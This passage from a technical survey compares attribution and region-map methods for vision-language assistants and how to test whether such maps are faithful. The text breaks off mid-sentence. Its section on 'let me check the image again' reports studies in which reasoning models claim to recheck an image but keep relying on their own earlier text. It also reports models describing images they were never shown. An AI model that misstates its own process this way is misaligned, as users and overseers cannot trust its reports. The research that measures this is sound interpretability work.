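VTRACE is fast for long answers because it builds the matrix only once. Explaining every generated token took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single span.

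### Fewer hops, or a conserved flow

FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues developed for text models, traces the evidence back in a few large steps. It first divides the answer's credit among all earlier tokens. A second round then traces the reasoning tokens back, weighting each by the credit it received in the first. If the first round gives the image 5% and the reasoning 85%, and the second gives the image 20% of the reasoning's credit, the image's final score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.22.

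Pan and colleagues used one such extra round in every experiment. On questions that require several facts, tracing every reasoning token separately improved the deletion score only from 0.128 to 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. One round may therefore be enough for many texts. The image's share in VTRACE was still rising after eight links, but the two methods define their links differently, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

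FlowTracer starts from plain attention weights, averaged over heads and layers. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, compute for each token $i$ the total weight $h(i)$ of all paths from it to the answer, then rescale the links:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The links out of each token now sum to one, and none of the flow goes to text that did not contribute to the answer. In the three-token chain, $h$ is 0.5 for "badge" and 0.52 for the patch, so 96% of the patch's flow goes through "badge" and 4% goes directly to "officer".

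The rescaling divides out $h(i)$, the patch's total influence, so the wall patch's outgoing links would also sum to one, even though that patch has much less influence. In its original form, FlowTracer therefore shows which words carry the evidence better than it shows which inputs matter, and this may be why it performs less well as a region map.

Dong and colleagues built it to choose which reasoning tokens to reward during training, and it suits that purpose better. On school mathematics problems, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of the answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow.

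### What is new in a word, and what it rests on

Unlike a path sum, TAM subtracts from a word's map whatever the earlier words' maps already contain. If the maps for "cap" and "badge" mark the cap, TAM removes the cap from the map for "officer", while a path sum credits the cap with contributing to "officer" through those words.

Both maps can be useful. Subtraction is meant to show what image evidence a word adds, while the path sum is meant to show all the image evidence the word depends on, directly or through earlier reasoning. The maps should differ most for conclusions, which often add nothing new from the image.

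A total-influence map is easy to misread when a word is wrong. If an assistant writes the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp" for an image with no lamp, the sofa may have led it to write "sofa", which then made "lamp" more likely. The total map for "lamp" would correctly mark the sofa as an influence, but a reader could easily conclude that the assistant mistook part of the sofa for a lamp. Showing the direct links, $g\hat W$, beside the total, $R$, helps to distinguish these cases. If the direct map is nearly blank and the total map is bright, the evidence probably came through the text.

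In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked assistants to compare pairs of nearly identical pictures. In some cases the attention map located the object that had changed, but the written reasoning described the change wrongly. A total map for the conclusion could then mark the correct object even though the conclusion rests on a false description of the change.

### Maps of "let me check the image again"

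Assistants that reason at length often write that they are checking the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true. They made 800 pairs of similar images, each with a question whose answer differs between the two images. After an assistant had reasoned about the first image, they added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the image with the second one and let the assistant continue. An assistant that checked the image should detect the conflict and answer for the new image.

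Most answers didn't adjust to the second image. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct for the second image, first when the assistant saw only that image and then after the swap. "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length.

| Model | Second image only | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B, Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 |
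| Qwen3-VL 235B, Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL 28B, Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 |

The largest drop was 60.3 points. Accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the reasoning about the original image. But Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking recovered to 85.4% when a user asked it in a separate turn to look again, even with all of that reasoning still in place. The model could therefore use the new image but usually relied on its own text. In ordinary use that text describes the right image, so relying on it does much less harm.

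A region map drawn for the sentence about checking could easily mislead, because once plotting code rescales the colours, the model could appear to have carefully examined the image again. In layer 55 of the 235B Thinking model, average attention to the image rose only from 1.35 to 2.41 (probably percentages) after that sentence.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to too little attention, since the user's request produced a rise about twice as large. But the larger rise started lower, at 0.65, and ended at 2.85, not much above the 2.41 where the smaller one ended. In layer 57, the two rises ended at almost the same level (1.20 and 1.21). The amount of attention therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Doubling attention to the image raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below its 76.0% without a swap.

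Explaining why the assistant wrote the sentence is no more useful. The two Qwen3-VL Thinking models that Shi and colleagues examined used reflective words such as "wait" in 93% and 97% of their responses, so the content of a particular picture can have little to do with whether those words appear.

Path sums have a related weakness. VTRACE computes its links from one pass over the finished text, regardless of which image the assistant had when it wrote that text. After a swap, it could trace the answer through the old reasoning to patches of the new image, which did not influence that reasoning. The image pairs would therefore make a good test for such methods. For a single answer, the simplest check is to change the relevant region just after the assistant writes "let me check the image again", let it keep writing, and see whether its answer changes.

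## Separating image evidence from language priors

A region map shows how the image evidence for a word is spread over the picture, but usually not how much evidence there is. In a hypothetical example, covering the dog lowers the log-probability of "dog" by 2.0, and covering the sofa lowers it by 0.4. Covering the side table lowers the log-probability of "lamp" by only 0.10, and covering the sofa lowers it by 0.02. Plotting code then rescales each map, turning both pairs of scores into 1.0 and 0.2. The two overlays look equally bright, even though the picture hardly affected the probability of "lamp".

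An attribution map therefore needs to be accompanied by a number showing how much the word depends on the image. There are several ways to calculate this number, and they can give very different results for the same word.

### The drop without the image

The simplest measure is how far a word's log-probability falls when the image is blurred or missing, the same ratio that Xing and colleagues use to select tokens. Contrastive decoding uses this comparison to change what the assistant writes. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), the assistant processes both the real picture $v$ and a copy $v'$ covered in random noise, then takes the next word from

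$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z(v) - \alpha\, z(v')\big]$$

where $z$ stands for the logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "lamp" has a probability of 0.30 with the real picture and 0.25 with the noisy one, while "table" has 0.28 and 0.08. With $\alpha = 1$, their relative scores are 0.30²/0.25 = 0.36 and 0.28²/0.08 = 0.98, so the assistant writes "table". The subtraction could also promote an absurd word that is very improbable with the picture and even less probable without it. To prevent this, the method drops words with a low probability under the real picture, as *CONCOR* (2026) explains.

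However, noise is not a neutral baseline. In the paper that introduced the method, assistants given distorted pictures more often hallucinated objects that commonly appear near a dining table. If noise raised the probability of "lamp" to 0.40, its log-probability would be 0.29 higher than with the real picture. The real picture would then count as evidence against "lamp", even though the assistant wrote the word.

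*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a different photograph as the baseline instead. It argues that language priors stay the same across images, so subtracting the set of plausible words for the second photograph removes the priors and leaves the visual content. The method also requires the two photographs to have little in common, because if both show a dog, the subtraction removes real evidence for "dog".

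### Dividing the credit between image and text

A single drop can't show how the image and the text work together. Yuan and colleagues measure three drops in the log-probability of the response: $D_I$ without the image, $D_T$ without the prompt text, and $D_{IT}$ without either. They then divide the joint drop using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I)$$

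Suppose the drops are 3 without the image, 5 without the text and 6 without either. Removing the image first causes a drop of 3, but removing it after the text adds only 6 − 5 = 1. The image's credit is the average of these, 2. The text's credit is the average of 5 and 6 − 3 = 3, which is 4. The two credits add up to the joint drop of 6, and the image's share is one third.

The split can give the image a 50% share whether the image is indispensable or unnecessary. If a word needs both the image and the question, all three drops might be 5, and each side gets 2.5. If either one is enough by itself, the drops might be 0, 0 and 5, and each side again gets 2.5. Reporting the three drops along with the share distinguishes these cases.

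Yuan and colleagues use the share as a scaling factor in VTRACE to rank image patches and prompt words in one list. When Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs, the ten highest-ranked tokens included seven image patches under VTRACE and none under IFR or FlashTrace. On average, however, the rescaling helped only a little, raising the insertion score for the combined ranking from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowering the deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187. VTRACE skips the rescaling when either credit is zero or negative, because scaling by a share of −10%, for example, would make no sense.

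### Shares from individual tokens

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, treat every input token as a player. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output word's probability when that token joins others that are already visible. With $N$ tokens there are $2^N$ combinations, so they sample only $2N+1$ of them. If $\phi_j^t$ is the value of input token $j$ for output token $t$, they calculate

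$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t, \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j} |\phi_j|}$$

where $T$ is the number of output tokens. They group the image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 36, so that neither side gains from having more players.

The table gives the text's share as a percentage, from 100 examples per dataset. The last two columns cover explanations the assistant wrote after answering and reasoning it wrote before answering.

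| Assistant | Answers, VQAv2 | Answers, GQA | Explanations, VQAv2 | Reasoning, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 90 | 63 | 61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 97 | 96 | 69 | 71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 89 | 90 | 84 | 83 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 86 | 83 | 83 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that vision-language assistants rely mostly on text. They ask why a model would use the image so little to produce an answer and then use it to explain that answer.

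The high text shares are weaker evidence of language priors than they look. The text includes the question, which the assistant needs in order to know what to answer. mPLUG-Owl3 answered 86% of the VQAv2 questions correctly with a text share of 85%, which is compatible with careful use of the image. Because the shares are computed from absolute values, two patches with contributions of 0.1 and −0.1 add 0.2 to the image's total, although their effects cancel. The method also rescales the contributions to each output token, so "of" counts as much as "yellow". The difference in text share between answers and explanations is probably more informative than either share alone.

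### Influence as regions appear

Chen and colleagues built a measure into EAGLE that handles words like "cup" in the plant-pot example, whose probability rises and then falls. They restore the regions in the order EAGLE found, and add up how far the word's probability $p$ is above its lowest point:

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \Big( p(y_t \mid \pi_{:r}) - \min_{1 \le j \le N} p(y_t \mid \pi_{:j}) \Big)$$

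Here $N$ is the number of regions and $\pi_{:r}$ contains the first $r$ of them. If the probability of "cup" is successively 0.90, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.42, the score is 0.48 + 0.46 + 0.18 + 0 = 1.12. A high score means that the image changed the probability, but not necessarily that the probability rose overall.

The formula's minimum starts from the first region, so it leaves out the empty picture. If one region alone raises a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.88, the formula doesn't count that increase. The problem should be milder with EAGLE's usual 64 regions, since one small region rarely determines a word.

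The algorithm listing in the same paper's supplement uses a different formula, which adds up how far the probability is *below* its maximum. The two formulas can rank words in opposite orders. A word whose probability goes through 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 2.4 on the first formula and 0.8 on the second, while a word whose probability goes through 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.8 on the first and 2.4 on the second. The listing also normalises the scores, which can bring back the problem that made a second number necessary.

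### "Dog" and "lamp" on each measure

The next table applies three of these measures to the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp", with the prompt "Describe the image". All the values are invented, and the probabilities with the real and the blurred picture are the ones used earlier for this caption. For EAGLE's score, the probability of "dog" is 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90 as the four regions appear, and that of "lamp" is 0.45, 0.42, 0.33 and 0.30.

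| Measure | "dog" | "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, real picture | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Probability, blurred picture | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Drop without the image | 2.89 | 0.18 |
| Drop without the prompt | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Drop without both | 3.20 | 0.20 |
| Image's Shapley credit | 2.99 | 0.18 |
| Image's share | 93% | 90% |
| EAGLE's influence score | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The drop clearly separates "dog" from "lamp". The share hardly separates them, because it is a fraction of each word's total, which is 3.20 for "dog" but only 0.20 for "lamp". EAGLE's score reverses their order, because the first region alone is nearly enough to determine "dog". Including the empty picture in the minimum would give 3.37 for "dog" and 0.50 for "lamp".

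The 90% for "lamp" also depends on what counts as text. VTRACE removes only the prompt and keeps the words the assistant has already written, even though most of the language prior for "lamp" comes from "sofa beside a". If removing those words along with the prompt caused a drop of 3.00, and removing the image as well brought the drop to 3.10, the image's credit would be (0.18 + 3.10 − 3.00)/2 = 0.14, and its share would fall from 90% to about 5%. For a word in the middle of a caption, the plain drop is the safest of these numbers to report.

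### What stands in for the missing image

All these measures depend on what replaces the image. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) provide a useful check in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. They asked assistants to rate how concrete a word is from 1 to 5. The rating concerns the word alone, so the accompanying picture should make no difference. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) against human ratings.

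| Assistant | No image | White image | Random noise | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.745 | 0.933 | 1.187 | 1.511 |
| InternVL3 | 0.883 | 0.996 | 1.700 | 1.504 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.377 | 1.356 | 1.358 | 1.357 |
| Pixtral | 1.138 | 0.925 | 1.105 | 1.444 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 1.085 | 1.022 | 1.178 |

Inputs that should be equally uninformative had quite different effects on every assistant except LLaVA-1.5. The unrelated photograph was the most damaging for three of the five assistants, which suggests that priors can change when one picture replaces another.

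A model's accuracy without the image depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average and often described images they had not been given. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. A measure that subtracts the model's answer without the image therefore has no single baseline to use.

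Comparing a picture with a version edited to change the right answer is more informative than comparing it with an empty one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 such pairs, including an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL 3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for both pictures. A blur test could have missed this reliance on the familiar count, because the model might need to see an ostrich before it answers "two". The picture would then strongly affect the answer, but mainly by triggering the prior.

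### How often answers barely need the picture

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the probability of the original answer fell by less than 30% when Xing and colleagues blurred the whole image.

| Assistant | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Cambrian | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

By this measure, most answers depend on the image. But small drops in token probability compound over a long answer. If each of ten tokens becomes 5% less probable, the whole answer becomes about 40% less probable. Differences in answer length could therefore explain part of the gap between the assistants.

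Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports much higher rates of insensitivity. Across six assistants and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the outputs hardly changed when Zhang blurred the region relevant to the question. An output counts as hardly changed if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the blur is below 0.05. For a yes/no answer that starts at a probability of 0.99, this allows a fall to about 0.92. The cutoff is stricter than the 30% used by Xing and colleagues, so it can't explain the higher rates.

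Zhang differs mainly in leaving the rest of the picture visible. On 200 questions for Qwen3-VL 8B, blurring the region left 41.5% of the outputs nearly unchanged, but blurring the whole picture left only 6% nearly unchanged. The model can often infer the answer from context when one region is missing. The blurred area also follows the object's outline, so a blurred spoon may still be recognisable by its shape.

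About half of POPE's questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture, yet the automatic detector found a "relevant region" for more than 97% of the questions. For absent objects, it must usually have marked something else. If it marked a fork when the question was about a spoon, blurring the fork shouldn't change an assistant's correct answer that there is no spoon. The highest rate in the range, also 97%, is a poor guide to typical questions because the rates were usually highest on HallusionBench, where many pictures are charts and diagrams and the detector failed on about 19% of the questions.

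Zhang argues that the assistants' encoders detect that evidence is missing, but their language models don't use that information. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL's output was insensitive to blurring, a simple classifier using each assistant's own encoder could tell blurred pictures from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy. The most probable token changed in only 2–11% of cases. But a detectable blur isn't always a reason to change the answer, so an assistant may be right to keep it.

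Zhou and colleagues blurred whole pictures at seven increasing strengths and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at all seven. About half of the answers on RePOPE were unchanged, and over 90% of those were correct. They repeated the test to rule out lucky matches, since seven independent guesses at a yes/no question would all match the original answer only 1 time in 128. But an assistant's answers to blurred pictures aren't independent guesses. If it says "no" whenever it can't make anything out, every original "no" stays the same at all seven strengths. About half the right answers on the benchmark are "no", so even an assistant that relies on the image whenever it is clear could produce this result.

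The figures from *Mirage* compare accuracy with and without images rather than checking whether individual answers change. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options.

### Dependent on the image and still wrong

None of these measures tests whether a word is true. Chen and colleagues describe a case where LLaVA-1.5 mistook a surfboard for a snowboard, and EAGLE traced the error to the surfboard, so the false word did depend on the image. An assistant that calls a banana yellow from its language prior will usually be right.

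Zhang's results show the same thing on a larger scale. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the least sensitive fifth and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the pattern reversed, and the model got 15% of the least sensitive questions wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

If the side table in the dog photograph held a tall vase that looked like a lampshade, the image might raise the probability of "lamp" from 0.25 to 0.90. Removing the image would then lower the log-probability of "lamp" by 1.28 instead of 0.18, even though the photograph would still contain no lamp.

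## Testing whether a region map is faithful

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* rejects deletion and insertion tests for assistants, for reasons given in its supplement. An assistant writes new text for each masked picture, so the tester may have no fixed word to follow from one picture to the next. Classifiers avoid this problem because they always return a probability for a class such as "goldfish", however much of the picture the tester covers.

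They also consider the amount of computation unacceptable. Each word has its own map, which requires one run at each masking level, so a 20-word caption at ten levels takes 200 runs.

### Holding the answer fixed

Teacher forcing keeps the response fixed, so no word disappears when the image is masked. Yuan and colleagues score the fixed response under each masked input by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity. Gong and colleagues also rescored fixed captions and included TAM in their comparison, so the test can be run on TAM. Each word's map still needs its own masked images, but scoring each image takes one forward pass instead of generating a new caption, and a tester can limit the work to the nouns.

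However, the assistant may no longer be likely to write the forced words. In the example of the blurred painting, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.001 under the blur, and "Leonardo" has a probability of 0.30 after the tester supplies "Yes, the painting was created by". The model would reach that point in only about one in a thousand answers, so a map's score there may have little to do with the answers the assistant would give.

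Masked pictures also look nothing like ordinary photographs, and this affects the scores. On the OpenPSG dataset, Gong and colleagues started with a blank canvas and restored the top-ranked 5% of pixels. For all seven methods they compared, this made the caption less likely than it was with the canvas blank, by 3 to 12 points on a scale where the intact picture scores 100. A few scattered pixels apparently mislead the model more than they inform it, so the start of an insertion curve may be a poor guide to where the evidence is.

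For short answers, the tester can mask the picture, ask the question again and count how often the answer changes. The objection from TAM's developers doesn't apply here, because the test measures changes in the text. Asking again also captures effects that pass through earlier words, which teacher forcing hides. But the measure is coarse. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer usually stays the same, so the test doesn't detect the drop.

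### Grading a method on what it optimises

EAGLE and the mask method that Xing and colleagues adapted from iGOS++ both optimize nearly the same quantities that the deletion and insertion tests measure. When they get the best scores on these tests, this mainly shows that the optimization worked.

The scores have some value because the marked regions do change the output under that kind of masking. But a search may find spots where blurring disturbs the model regardless of what they contain. There is some reason for suspicion, because when Xing and colleagues compared their maps with the human attention maps in VQA-HAT, they found rank correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, and an overlap of about 1%.

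Xing and colleagues point out that a model needn't rely on the regions people look at. But in Shen's deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the human maps beat every automatic method. Either LLaVA relies on very different regions from Qwen, or the optimised masks miss much of what LLaVA uses. The penalty that keeps the masks small could explain the low overlap, but it doesn't obviously explain a negative correlation. Running the same tests with the human maps on LLaVA-1.5 would help show which explanation is right.

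A simple precaution is to test a map with a different intervention from the one used to produce it. If the method optimised the map using blur, the tester can cover regions with grey squares instead, or use a generative editor to replace the object, and then ask the question again.

### Outlines and mistakes

The pointing game and overlap scores avoid this circularity because they compare the map with outlines drawn by people. This also means that they measure the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, and they are most misleading when the assistant's answer is wrong.

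Xing and colleagues describe a flower whose colour LLaVA-OneVision mistakenly reported as yellow. The map for this answer marked the pistil instead of the petals, which explains the mistake. This map would score close to zero if compared with an outline of the petals, while a map that wrongly marked the petals would score well and hide the cause of the error.

They also took 100 random samples and judged whether each map marked a sensible region. The models often failed spatial and reasoning questions even when the region was sensible, while Cambrian did well on counting questions with regions that didn't match human intuition. A sharp map doesn't indicate a correct answer either. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct, over 3,090 examples.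 Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so those patches did contain information the models needed.

### AnswerMap's two tests

*AnswerMap* compares its method with several others on two tests that need no human outlines. In the agreement test, the assistant receives a description such as "the dog on the sofa" and points to the object by writing coordinates. The score is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance.

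In the deletion test, the researchers divide each map into an 8 by 8 grid, grey out the parts of the picture under the eight highest cells and ask the question again. They use only questions that the assistant answered correctly with the full picture. The results below are for Qwen3-VL 4B. The descriptions come from RefCOCOg, while TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

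| Method | Agreement, RefCOCOg | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| T-MM | 0.66 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Rollout | 0.46 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The agreement test suits AnswerMap unusually well because both the map and the reference point come from prompting the same model to locate the described object. Locating an object is a different task from explaining an answer. If the assistant says the dog is old, the evidence may be its grey muzzle, but the model would point to the middle of the dog.

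The size of the lead also depends on the measure. When the researchers reduced each map to its average position and correlated this with the model's point, the correlation was 0.67 for AnswerMap's standard version and 0.71 for T-MM.

Attention scored 0.38, which is worse than chance, but it is easy to read too much into this result. The researchers chose the best layer from 200 examples and appear to have averaged all the heads in it, which obscures the few heads that locate objects. They also tried picking heads separately for each image, which did no better than noise, but they didn't test the more accurate version by Kang and colleagues, which fixes the heads in advance. On Qwen3-VL 8B, attention scored 0.63, which is above chance and the best of the competing methods.

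On deletion, AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion nearly vanishes with other models.

| Assistant | AnswerMap | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 53.4 | 48.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.1 | 50.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 45.8 | 45.0 | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 50.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |

With at most 400 questions, a gap of 0.8 points is about three answers. AnswerMap therefore finds the regions that matter about as well as occlusion does, with a quarter of the computation.

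Masking can also mislead. Among the questions whose answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the whole picture, greying AnswerMap's eight cells still changed 22% of the answers, compared with 2.4% for random cells. If an answer doesn't change when the whole picture is removed, it shouldn't depend on an eighth of the picture. Perhaps the model guessed well without the picture, but read the wrong words when only the right ones were hidden. The deletion test counts these changes as evidence that the answer depended on the region, although part of the effect comes from what remained visible.

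### X-rays on which the marked region matters

An overlap score would say more about faithfulness if the tester knew that the model had used the outlined region. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* builds a benchmark on this idea. It uses X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around findings, and asks six assistants questions such as whether there is evidence of an enlarged heart. It then keeps a case only if it passes three checks:

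- The assistant answers correctly.
- The answer flips when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, removes the finding from inside the box.
- The answer stays the same after each of two edits outside the box.

Between 1.4% and 20.3% of the questions passed the filtering, depending on the model and the dataset. Most of the discarded cases were wrong answers or right answers that failed an editing check, so an expert's box is often a poor guide to what the model used. In total, 1,880 cases remained for direct yes/no answers.

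The researchers compared 11 existing methods with their own, MedFocus, which blacks out one anatomical region at a time and reports the one that matters most. They turned the other methods' maps into boxes by keeping roughly the top tenth of each map. Each cell below gives, as percentages, the intersection over union with the expert's box and then the precision, which is the share of the marked area inside that box.

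| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 / 64.7 | 14.9 / 16.0 | 33.0 / 41.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 / 39.3 | 7.7 / 7.7 | 22.7 / 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 / 44.8 | 8.5 / 12.0 | 20.3 / 26.0 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 / 60.3 | 13.6 / 22.1 | 20.6 / 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 / 50.4 | 10.1 / 14.2 | 16.8 / 33.8 |
| Single attention head | 15.9 / 48.2 | 6.9 / 11.1 | 14.3 / 31.4 |
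| Integrated gradients | 11.7 / 46.4 | 9.4 / 15.1 | 13.1 / 33.9 |
| Rollout | 2.7 / 12.7 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 2.8 / 9.3 |

Gradient-weighted attention ranks second on ImaGenome by intersection over union, but its boxes contain at least 99.9% of the experts' area, and its precision is almost identical to its intersection over union. This happens when a method marks nearly the whole image. Its precision is therefore a useful baseline for what a method would score by marking everything. Rollout's precision is far below that baseline on all three datasets, so it mostly marked the wrong places.

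Precision seems fairer than intersection over union here. The editing check shows that the box contains something the answer depends on, but not that every part of the box matters. If the model recognises an enlarged heart from its left edge, a map of that edge is correct but has a low intersection over union with the box. On precision, occlusion scores close to MedFocus on ImaGenome and higher on the other two datasets.

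MedFocus also has an advantage on ImaGenome because it takes its list of anatomical regions and its reference X-rays from that dataset. It beats the next-best method in intersection over union by 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and only about 1 on VinDr-CXR.

The rule for drawing boxes also affects the ranking. When the researchers used 144 separate questions to choose the cutoff for three of the methods, average intersection over union rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Occlusion lost its clear lead over the other two, while MedFocus, which needs no cutoff, stayed ahead of all three at 37.9%. RISE may have done poorly because it used only 64 masks, a tiny fraction of the usual number.

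The benchmark is still the best of these attempts to connect a human outline with what a model used. But it covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether a method explains mistakes. Those answers are also all "yes", because the researchers kept only X-rays that show the finding.

### Controls that cost little

A map's score should be compared with what a useless map would get. *AnswerMap* includes two controls that change the picture but keep the model's original point fixed. With a blank picture, the map was flat and agreement was exactly 0.5. With a picture from another example, agreement was 0.475, and the map's average position was further from the point than the centre of the picture was. The map therefore depends on the picture it was made from. But any object detector would pass the same controls, so they don't show that an answer depends on the marked region.

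Random regions must match the map's region in size, and the result also depends on where they can fall. Painting eight cells grey, chosen at random from the whole grid, changed 8.2% of the TextVQA answers. Choosing only from cells that no method had marked lowered the figure to 3.3%. Cells drawn from the whole grid sometimes cover the evidence, so testers should report which cells they drew from.

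Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so the centre of the picture is another useful control. On RefCOCOg, the average position of the best layer's attention fell inside the correct box 40.0% of the time. Always choosing the centre gave 40.5%.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical assistant, on chest X-rays, using displaced boxes as controls. The model's strongest attention covered 3.7% of the radiologist's box, 4.2% of a shifted copy and 5.2% of a random box far away, so it missed the findings by more than chance would explain.

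The likely reason is that attention favours particular positions. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examines four assistants on 1,800 questions and reports that their attention concentrates along the border of the image. It measures this by enrichment, a region's share of the attention divided by its share of the patches. In a 24 by 24 grid, the outermost ring has 92 of the 576 patches, or 16%. If it received 32% of the attention, its enrichment would be 2. Since findings and photographed objects are mostly away from the border, a map that favours the border can easily do worse than a random one.

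Sadanandan and Behzadan also greyed out MedGemma's 256 image patches one at a time and compared the effects with attention. The rank correlation was −0.098 for the base model and, on a coarser grid, −0.117 for Qwen3-VL 8B. It was positive, at 0.137, for LLaVA-RAD, an assistant built for X-rays, but 99.1% of that model's answers were the same without any image. Its attention map agreed with effects that were close to zero, so a tester should first check whether the image affects the answers.

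Patch-by-patch occlusion is also an imperfect test, because it misses evidence that appears twice, and on an X-ray a grey square can look like a patch of disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this second problem in CheXagent, another X-ray assistant, by covering either the radiologist's box or a random box of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box weakened the answer more than covering the random one, by 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur, so the grey fill didn't create the effect. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.04 and could have been chance.

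They also ran their tests on two X-ray classifiers, to show that the tests can detect a good map. This is a sensible control, but its results are less clear than the paper suggests. The classifiers' maps did beat shuffled ones on every measure of location. Yet one classifier's map peaked inside the radiologists' outline in only 37.5% of cases, compared with 44% to 51% for gradient-weighted attention in MedGemma. On the insertion test, the classifier's map beat a random one by 0.024, and the assistants' maps differed from random by up to the same amount, so the test barely distinguished the supposedly good map from the supposedly bad ones.

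### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing because it traces the edges in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this, which replaces a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains the trained model should change as the weights do. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when little of the trained model remained.

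*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures how much randomising a model's weights changes its maps, using the absolute rank correlation between the maps before and after. In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), IIA, one of the methods that Xing and colleagues tested on LLaVA, had low correlations on an image classifier. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of a classifier had been randomised. That test used older LRP rules, so the result may not apply to AttnLRP. The test closest to an assistant's encoder is in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), which randomises the weights of a 12-block vision transformer three blocks at a time.

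All these tests used image classifiers. An assistant has three trained parts, and randomising all of them together wouldn't show which one a map depends on. A tester could instead proceed as follows:
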